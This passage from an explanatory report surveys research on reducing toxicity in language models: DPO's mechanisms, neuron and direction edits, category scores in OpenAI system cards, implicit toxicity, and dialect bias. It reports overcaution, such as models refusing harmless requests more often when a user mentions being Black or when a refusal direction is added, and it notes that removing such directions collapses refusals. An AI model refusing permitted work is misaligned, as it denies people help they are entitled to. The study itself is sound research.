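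DPO partly corrects for this, because it gives more weight to pairs the model still gets wrong. Each pair's weight is proportional to 1 − σ(β ln *P* − β ln *N*), which is 0.5 for a pair the model hasn't learned and about 0.05 for one it has. In the example, threats account for 1% of the total weight at first and about 9% once the model has learned the other pairs. But a developer who stops training when the average loss levels off may stop before the extra weight on threats makes much difference. Adding more comparisons about threats would help, and so would tracking the loss separately for each kind of toxicity.

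Zhang and colleagues found that their instruction-trained models scored lower than the base versions on every Perspective attribute they charted, with notable drops in profanity, insult and severe toxicity. Threats and identity attacks were already rarer in the base models, so they could not fall as much. Among outputs with high overall toxicity, both versions scored similarly high on profanity and insult. Training seems to have made toxic outputs rarer without making the remaining ones much milder. It isn't clear how much of this came from preference training, since instruction-trained models also learn from examples of good answers.

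### Preference training on GPT-2

The shortage of threats in the comparisons would matter less if a model used the same internal mechanisms for threats as for insults, because training against insults would also reduce threats. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for these mechanisms in GPT-2 medium.

Each layer of GPT-2 contains a block of 4,096 neurons. Neuron *i* has a fixed vector, *v*ᵢ, which it adds to the model's activations after multiplying it by a number, *m*ᵢ, that depends on the text so far:

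block output = Σᵢ *m*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

The activations eventually determine the probability of each next word, so every vector makes some words more likely and others less. Lee and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell toxic comments from non-toxic ones, which it did with 94% accuracy. They then picked the 128 neurons, out of about 98,000, whose vectors were closest in direction to the probe's.

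These vectors seem to specialise. One promotes swear words, another "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", a third "idiots" and "stupid", and a fourth sexual terms. None of the seven that Lee and colleagues list promotes words about violence. The model may still have neurons that help it write threats, but they would be hard to spot this way because they would promote ordinary words such as "break".

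Average toxicity on 1,199 hard prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.305 when the swear-word vector was subtracted from the last layer's activations, and to 0.245 when the probe's direction was subtracted instead.

Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO, which lowered toxicity to 0.208. They built the preference pairs without human comparisons. For each of 24,576 Wikipedia prompts, the preferred text was GPT-2's ordinary continuation, and the rejected text was one that PPLM, the steering method described earlier, had pushed towards toxicity using the probe. The words closest to the probe's direction are nearly all obscenities, so the rejected texts may have included few threats. The published scores cover only overall toxicity, so they can't confirm or rule this out.

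DPO barely changed the model's weights. Each set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the toxic vectors were still there. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the activations that made the toxic neurons respond less. To confirm that DPO had bypassed these neurons rather than removed them, Lee and colleagues took seven of them and multiplied the weights that activate them by ten. Toxicity went back up to 0.458, slightly above its level before training.

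### Corrections to the 2024 account

That account attributes most of the improvement to a few toxic neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested it on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO and changed nothing else. If quieter toxic neurons explained the improvement, this change should have reproduced most of it.

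| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | With only the toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% |

The rest of the effect came from small changes spread over all the neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of them pushed the activations less towards toxicity than before and the others pushed them more, so the fall in toxicity was the difference between two large opposing effects. When Yang and colleagues copied over only the changes that reduced toxicity, it fell more than it had with DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in the other two models.

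The analyses above treat toxicity as a single direction. In a preliminary analysis of GPT-2, Yang and colleagues instead used three directions, each associated with different toxic words. Most neurons then no longer fitted neatly into a toxic or a non-toxic group, because the same neuron could reduce toxicity along one direction and increase it along another. This is the closest the research on DPO comes to showing one kind of toxicity rising as another falls, but the finding concerns single neurons, and Yang and colleagues didn't check whether the model's outputs changed in the same way.

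*Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows why removing toxic neurons does so little. Switching off the 500 most toxic neurons lowered the toxicity score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. A neuron's multiplier can be negative, which reverses its effect, so a neuron that normally promotes harmless words can promote swear words instead. The model can therefore still write toxic text by combining the remaining neurons.

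Their remedy, GloSS, removes several directions. It collects candidate directions from every layer by comparing the model's activations on toxic and harmless sentences, keeps the most toxic candidates, and edits the weights so that the neuron blocks can no longer produce output along them. Duan and colleagues argue that all layers share the toxic directions, because directions taken from a middle layer also produced toxic words in early and late layers. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) found less similarity between layers in Llama 3.1 8B, where the toxicity directions of most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5.

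GloSS lowered toxicity more than DPO did in Duan and colleagues' tests, but it probably removes some kinds of toxicity better than others. It scores a direction's toxicity by counting how many of the words the direction promotes are on a list of bad words. A direction that promoted "break", "kill" and "hurt" would score low, so GloSS might leave it in place. *Breaking Bad Tokens* has a similar bias, because it found its toxic features by feeding the model a string of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms. Duan and colleagues note that any other measure of toxicity could replace the word list, so a developer could rank the directions by a classifier's threat score instead.

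### One direction or several

The directions in *DAPI* suggested that a model represents the facets partly together, with insult close to obscenity and threat further away. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) found even more overlap in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained 55 probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each for a different kind of harmful request, including racial hate, weapons and employment scams. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the probes' weights.

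That is a very high degree of sharing. If the probes' directions are equally long and every pair has the same cosine similarity ρ, the share of the main direction is

(1 + 54ρ) / 55

A share of 95% requires a similarity of about 0.95. With a similarity of 0.5, the share would be 51%.

The design of the experiment may have produced much of this agreement. Each probe was trained on only 10 harmful prompts and 10 safe ones, and the safe prompts came from a general collection of instructions. Probes for racial hate and for scams could therefore both succeed by detecting anything that didn't look like one of those instructions. The words "quantify", "within" and "better" were among those that most strongly triggered the racial hate probe in one layer. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind but 65% on new collections of harmful and safe prompts, where guessing would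 score 50%.

Shah and colleagues' follow-up tests also suggest that the model doesn't represent harm along a single direction. After they removed each probe's direction from the activations, new probes could still detect the same kinds of harm with high accuracy. Removing all 55 directions hardly changed the model's behaviour, with the share of safe responses to a set of harmful requests going from 89% to 91%. Steering along the main direction had a larger effect, cutting the success rate of one automated attack from 94% to 50%. A direction can evidently be useful for controlling a model even when it doesn't contain all of the model's information about harm.

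Refusals also have separate directions that share control over the model's behavior. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated the direction associated with refusing each of 11 categories of request in Gemma 2 9B. The categories included hate speech and help with crimes, but also requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were nearly unrelated. Yet adding any one of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Which direction was added mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for clarification.

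Removing a direction was more selective. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for unsafe requests, refusals of hate speech and similar requests collapsed, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar result in the same model, where removing the features aligned with one category's direction mainly reduced refusals in that category.

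Training an assistant to refuse requests for insults will probably make it refuse requests for threats more often too, even if threats are rare in the preference comparisons. It may also make the assistant refuse more harmless requests. Refusing requests does not prevent toxicity that nobody asked for, such as when an assistant starts insulting a user during an argument.

### Turning down individual neurons

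Some researchers turn neurons down by degrees instead of switching them off. Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025), in *SGM*, did this in models that answer questions about images, adapting the method of *Whispering Experts*. They first measured how well each neuron distinguishes toxic from harmless examples. The measure, *a*, is the AUC introduced earlier, here the chance that a random toxic example activates the neuron more strongly than a random harmless one. If *a* is above 0.5, the program multiplies the neuron's activation by

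2(1 − *a*)

A neuron with an AUC of 0.9 keeps a fifth of its activation, and one with an AUC of 0.5 keeps all of it.

Rare kinds of toxicity are also at a disadvantage here if the examples carry a single "toxic" label. Suppose 60% of the toxic examples contain swearing and 2% contain a threat. A neuron that detects swearing perfectly but responds at random to everything else has an AUC of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so it keeps 40% of its activation. A neuron that detects threats equally well has an AUC of 0.51 and keeps 98%, so the program would leave the model's best threat detector almost unchanged. Calculating a separate AUC for each kind of toxicity would avoid this problem.

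Wang and colleagues give results by category for LLaVA-1.5 7B. The categories are topics of harmful requests, so "physical harm" covers more than threats. The published rates correspond to 25 responses in each of these three categories, and the table gives the number judged harmful.

| Category | Generated images, before → after | Images with added slogans, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 10 → 1 | 10 → 2 |
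| Physical harm | 13 → 1 | 6 → 2 |
| Sex | 16 → 2 | 14 → 1 |

Across all 13 categories, the rate of harmful responses fell from 46% to 3% with the first set of images and from 44% to 6% with the second. All three categories in the table clearly improved, but the counts are too small to rank them.

The model achieved this without refusing more often. A competing prompt-based method refused 41% of requests, compared with 0.2% for SGM. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of the intervention calculated from text alone. It also produced harmful responses to 6% of the images with slogans, but 161 of its 313 answers were shorter than 50 tokens, compared with 3 for SGM. A model that hardly answers will do well in every category, so results by category should be reported with a measure of usefulness.

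### How OpenAI's assistants do by category

For the assistants of 2025 and 2026, the most detailed public figures by category come from OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. Unlike Perspective API scores, these figures measure whether a response breaks OpenAI's policy for the category, whatever its tone. A courteous essay on why one ethnic group is inferior should fail. There is no category for swearing, so "That's a damn stupid idea" might well pass.

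OpenAI built the tests around cases that its models were getting wrong, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It also tests the models without the guard models and other filters used in the finished product.

The card for GPT-5.1, from November 2025, compares two pairs of models. OpenAI gives these shares of acceptable responses:

| Category | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5 Instant (October) | GPT-5.1 Instant |
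|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 81.5% | 74.7% | 74.5% | 83.6% |
| Hate | 88.3% | 83.9% | 80.6% | 89.7% |
| Sexual content | 90.6% | 89.5% | 95.1% | 91.7% |
| Violence | 94.6% | 93.0% | 95.3% | 93.8% |

In the Instant models, which answer without a long period of reasoning, failures fell by 36% for harassment and 47% for hate, but rose by about two-thirds for sexual content and by a third for violence. The average of the four pass rates still rose, from 86.4% to 89.7%. In an earlier update, between August and October 2025, GPT-5 Instant improved in all four categories.

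Results for the Thinking model got worse in all four categories. OpenAI describes "light regressions" in harassment, hateful language and sexual content, but "light" understates the change in harassment, where the failure rate rose from 18.5% to 25.3%.

GPT-5-Codex, a version for programming, also had mixed results. OpenAI reports that it scored 92.6% for non-violent hate, up from 88.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, but 71.9% for "harassment/threatening", down from 75.5%. OpenAI doesn't intend the model for general conversation, so the decline probably affected few users.

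Few public scores explicitly cover threats, and OpenAI soon stopped reporting this one. It still included the score in October 2025, when GPT-5 had improved from 65.3% in August to 70.6%, but the GPT-5.1 table from November has only "harassment". With GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI merged harassment and hate into a single test because the two overlapped. It also renamed the violence category "gore" and said the test hadn't changed, so the violence row in the table above mostly measures graphic descriptions, not threats. If a new model wrote fewer slurs but more threats against individuals, the merged score could stay the same.

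Since then, the significant changes have been in sexual content and gore. GPT-5.5 Instant differed significantly from GPT-5.3 Instant only in those two categories, and OpenAI found the same when it compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the June 2026 update of GPT-5.5 Instant. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna differed significantly only in gore.

The stability of the hate scores is less informative than it looks. In the August 2026 card for the GPT-5.6 updates, the scores take only three values: 96.5%, 98.2% and 100%. These values are consistent with a test of 57 prompts, in which each response is worth 1.8 percentage points. A model that passes all 57 could still fail about 5% of similar prompts.

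Results on hard prompts may also matter less than how often a model produces toxic text in normal use. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, argues that it matters little if determined users can extract hateful statements, as long as such outputs are rare in practice. The GPT-5.6 card compares models on real traffic, and thezvi reads the results as showing Sol level with GPT-5.5 or slightly better, except that it produced more sexual and gory text. More sexual text may be an improvement for users who asked for an erotic story. Thezvi's argument is weaker for threats and harassment, which can harm people who never used the assistant.

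OpenAI reports that, on spoken versions of synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 gave acceptable responses to 100% of the hate prompts and 97% of the sexual ones, up from 87% and 76% for the older voice mode.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol across all its safety evaluations and was less likely to refuse harmless requests. Astra's score for hate fell on prompts that combine text and images, but the drop was not statistically significant. The card gives no margin of error, so a real decline can't be ruled out.

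## Toxicity that contains no offensive words

A text can demean or threaten someone in polite language. Researchers call this implicit toxicity. It includes stereotypes ("Women are lovely colleagues, but you wouldn't want one running the budget"), demeaning claims presented as facts ("Immigrants from there have never valued education") and veiled threats ("You have a beautiful shop. It would be a shame if there were a fire").

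Implicit toxicity falls under the same facets as explicit toxicity. The first two of these invented sentences are identity attacks, and the third is a threat. A model's identity attack score could therefore fall because the model stopped using slurs, even if it wrote sentences like the first two as often as before.

### Why classifiers miss it

Toxicity classifiers learn from labelled comments, in which swear words and slurs are often the easiest clues. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) compared ten earlier collections of toxic and harmless text. In two of the largest, both from Twitter, more than two thirds of the posts contained swear words or slurs. A classifier trained on posts like these can do well by relying almost entirely on those words.

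The sentence about the shop has no such clue, since "beautiful", "shame" and "fire" are all common in harmless text. An insurance agent might say the same thing sincerely. Readers recognize the threat because they know how extortion works and who is speaking. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Perspective API systematically misses implicit hate speech, because recognizing it requires background knowledge. They also cite a study that compared the API's scores with human labels for incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The API's F1 score did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

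Hartvigsen and colleagues created ToxiGen to train classifiers to detect toxic statements they had been missing. They had OpenAI's GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half meant to be toxic and half harmless. About 98% contain no swear words or slurs. On a sample that people had checked, two existing classifiers had an AUC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. The researchers had deliberately made some of the statements difficult for classifiers, so this figure probably understates the classifiers' usual performance slightly. After further training on ToxiGen, the AUCs rose to 0.96 and 0.93. The gains were smaller on three collections written mostly by people, where the better classifier reached only 0.66 to 0.71.

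A mitigation guided by a classifier that is sensitive to offensive words can therefore score very well while leaving almost all implicit toxicity in place. The training-data filter in the earlier example, for instance, removed every threat except those worded politely.

### DExperts on two sets of prompts

Surana and colleagues tried to measure this weakness in DExperts, which steers a model with an expert and an anti-expert. They used the smallest GPT-2 to generate one continuation per prompt, with prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, and counted the continuations that Perspective API scored at 0.5 or more for overall toxicity.

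| Prompts | Toxic without DExperts | Toxic with DExperts | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 4.2% | 0% | 100% |
| ToxiGen | Not tested | 1.5% | Unknown |

Surana and colleagues call the difference between 0% and 1.5% a "robustness gap". But they never ran GPT-2 on the ToxiGen prompts without DExperts, so we don't know how much DExperts reduced toxicity there and can't compare it with the reduction on the first set of prompts. DExperts removed 85% of the toxic outputs if GPT-2 alone would have produced them after 10% of the ToxiGen prompts, but only a quarter if it would have produced them after 2%.

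Continuations could also be longer on ToxiGen (30 tokens) than on RealToxicityPrompts (20 tokens), which gave the model more room to write something toxic. Surana and colleagues describe all of ToxiGen as implicit hate speech, although half of it is harmless by design. If their sample had the same mix, and the harmless prompts led to no toxic text, the toxicity rate on the toxic prompts was 3%.

A bigger problem is that Perspective API graded both tests. The 1.5% includes only the continuations it recognized as toxic, and it tends to miss implicit toxicity. If it detected one in five of the demeaning continuations, the true rate was 7.5%. The 0% on RealToxicityPrompts may be too low for the same reason.

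Surana and colleagues also report a "double penalty": DExperts took 3.2 seconds per continuation on ToxiGen, up from 2.0, and still produced more toxic text. They suggest that difficult prompts required more computation. But DExperts does the same calculation for every token, and a 50% increase in continuation length would alone raise the time to about 3 seconds.

The proposal to train the anti-expert on ToxiGen is sensible, since the anti-expert has learned mainly from openly abusive comments. To test it, someone would need to run GPT-2 with and without each version of the anti-expert on the same prompts and have people judge the outputs.

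### Judging people by their dialect

A model can also be prejudiced against a group without writing anything that a classifier or a reader would label toxic. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts a sociolinguistics experiment in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers.

They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation has "I am" in place of "I be". A program put each version separately into prompts such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be", and recorded the probability that the model gave to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". The score for an adjective *x* is

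*q*(*x*) = average over all pairs of ln [ *P*(*x* | African American English) / *P*(*x* | standard English) ]

If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after a tweet in African American English and 1% after its translation, that pair contributes ln 2, or 0.69. A positive average means the model associates the adjective with African American English. Hofmann and colleagues call these associations covert because the prompts never mention race, and they call associations overt when the prompt names African Americans. They repeated the covert test with 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect and got similar results.

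Hofmann et al. (2024) tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, for prejudice against speakers of African American English. The adjectives that GPT-4 most strongly associated with the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they preferred a death sentence to life in prison in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. No court decides cases this way, so these figures measure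 the models' prejudice and don't predict verdicts.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it, to see what the feedback changes. They took people's ratings of how favourable each adjective is, from −2 to 2, and averaged them over the adjectives each model most strongly associated with African Americans or their dialect.

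| Association | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overt, with race named | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert, from dialect alone | −1.15 | −1.03 |

(The journal article prints the first figure without its minus sign. An earlier version, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), includes it, and the reported test statistic fits the negative number.)

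The overt associations became much more favourable, while the change in the covert ones could be due to chance. With only nine prompts, the test could have missed a modest change. The true covert change could be anything from a fall of about 0.3 to a rise of about 0.6, but even the top of that range is less than half the overt improvement.

In Hofmann and colleagues' comparison, the strength of covert stereotypes rose from 0.153 to 0.187 after training with human feedback, but the difference was not significant. Their claim that models trained this way show stronger covert prejudice therefore overstates the result. Human feedback widened the gap between overt and covert associations because the overt ones improved.

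Favourable words can still express a stereotype. For example, "musical" is one of the adjectives GPT-3.5 most strongly associates with African Americans when race is mentioned explicitly. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that text the models wrote in this dialect tended to portray African Americans stereotypically, but in a more positive tone than text by real speakers. A toxicity classifier would probably give such text a low score.

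### Do the dialect findings hold up?

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in more than human feedback. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, avoided this problem by doing the preference training themselves and testing each model before and after. They trained Llama 3 8B with three methods, including DPO, and Mistral 7B with DPO.

The covert associations hardly changed after DPO. Llama 3's covert scores rose by 0.175 on average, but the scores for flattering and unflattering adjectives rose by similar amounts, so the balance between them stayed much the same. The overt associations changed more. Training on preference data translated into African American English didn't remove the covert associations either.

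Two of Barnhart and colleagues' results differ from the earlier finding that models' overt associations with African Americans are polite while their covert ones are hostile. Llama 3 associated both the most and the least favourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with standard English. The overt associations with African Americans were also unfavourable in every model they tested, including versions that Meta had trained to follow instructions. Overt scores are noisy because there are few ways to name a racial group, but the contrast may not apply to every model.

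In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 to rate the tweets in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated one tweet at a time, standard English scored higher on good traits and lower on bad ones, but most differences were small to moderate. When the models saw both versions together, as they might when ranking job applicants, the differences generally grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3.

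Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often made the bias worse, which Kondapally and colleagues present as contradicting the 2024 study. But their test, which asked about a tweet in a named dialect, isn't equivalent to that of Hofmann and colleagues, who asked about members of a named racial group. A model might call a tweet "unsophisticated" because it is informal, without having any view of its writer.

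Kondapally and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the bias shrank for half of the traits and grew for several others.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026), the broadest replication, tested ten open-weight models on 260 sentences, each written in four varieties of English. It measured how likely the models were to follow each sentence with adjectives that might matter to a landlord, neighbour or roommate. Negative adjectives were about 17% more likely after African American English than after standard English, and about 13% more likely after Nigerian Pidgin. All ten models showed the bias against African American English when judging a possible roommate.

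These dialect effects are small. They were only modestly larger than the effects in Abdullah and Orji's control, where the prompts differed only in a trivial preference, such as whether someone liked red or blue. Opposite adjectives also became more likely together. For example, Nigerian Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely for a roommate, by nearly the same amount, which doesn't fit any coherent stereotype.

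One possible explanation is that the dialects are unfamiliar to the models, which therefore predict the next word with less certainty. Abdullah and Orji found a correlation of 0.92 between a variety's perplexity and its association with negative adjectives, but from only four data points, one for each variety. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six recent models all had lower perplexity on a continuation in standard English, even when the preceding text was in African American English.

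Unfamiliarity with a dialect can't easily explain all of these associations. Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and neither accounted for the associations. In Abdullah and Orji's study, the associated adjectives also varied by dialect. For a prospective neighbour, African American English most increased the association with "shady", while Nigerian Pidgin increased the association with "foreign". "Foreign" could be a reasonable guess about where the speaker comes from, but "shady" is harder to excuse.

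Most later tests have therefore found bias in the same direction, but its size depends heavily on the method. None of these studies covers the leading commercial assistants of late 2026. Those are harder to test because the method needs the probabilities of particular words, and OpenAI's restrictions had already forced Hofmann and colleagues to modify some of their experiments on GPT-4.

### Harm that depends on an image

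Some implicit toxicity appears only when a reader combines text with a picture. The remark "Someone should check their sums" and a photograph of three women in an accountant's office are each inoffensive alone. Together they suggest that women can't do arithmetic.

*MDIT-Bench* (Jin, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this kind with 317,638 multiple-choice questions and applies it to 13 models that read images. Each question has one non-toxic answer, two toxic ones and two that are merely misleading, so random guessing would score 20%. Toxicity that depends on combining text and image appears in the medium level but not in the easy level.

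| Model | Easy level | Medium level |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 92.0% | 32.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 90.1% | 35.5% |
| BLIP2 | 84.3% | 40.9% |
| CogVLM2 | 83.4% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 74.3% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 62.9% | 67.2% |

Most models did far worse at the medium level, and many lost about half their remaining accuracy at a third, harder level. They did better on sexism than on prejudice about social class or subcultures.

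The medium scores may make the models seem less sensitive to toxicity than they are. LLaVA models often chose the misleading answers, which suggests that they sometimes misunderstood the question or the picture. The easy questions also came from a different dataset, so the easy and medium levels differ in more than how hidden the toxicity is. A model that picks a toxic answer from a list might not write one unprompted. All these models are also now old.

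### Disagreement among raters

Raters disagree about implicit harm, and some people would say this makes it too subjective to measure. When three people judged each of 792 ToxiGen statements as toxic, harmless or ambiguous, all three agreed on only 55% of the statements, while at least two agreed on 93%. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Hartvigsen and colleagues point out that the raters agreed with each other at least as well as raters in earlier studies of hate speech, so disagreement isn't unique to implicit toxicity. But the comparison may be too favorable, because many of the statements were harmless and raters may have found those easier to judge.

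The intended labels are less reliable than the raters' majority judgment. In a smaller test, people judged 95% of the statements from harmless prompts to be non-toxic, but only 68% of those from toxic prompts to be toxic. Hartvigsen and colleagues trained their classifiers on the intended labels, so the classifiers may have learned to flag many statements that most people would not consider toxic.

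A filter built from such a classifier could suppress legitimate discussion. "Landlords often assume that Black tenants are unreliable" describes a prejudice without endorsing it, but uses nearly the same words as a statement of that prejudice. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective API, an existing classifier, already makes this mistake by labeling counterspeech (replies that oppose hate) as hateful.

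Assistants can be overcautious too. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user mentioned being Black.

Stricter filters would wrongly block more harmless text. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 texts mentioning minority groups are demeaning, and a filter catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would block 16 demeaning texts and 98 harmless ones. That would be a bad tradeoff for a general-purpose assistant, especially as filters already tend to remove text about minority groups.

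This is a good argument against blocking every text that might be implicitly toxic, but a weak one against measuring implicit toxicity. A researcher can report how many raters objected to each output without deleting any outputs. The objection also has little force against correcting dialect bias, because giving the same statement the same rating in two dialects doesn't restrict what anyone can discuss.
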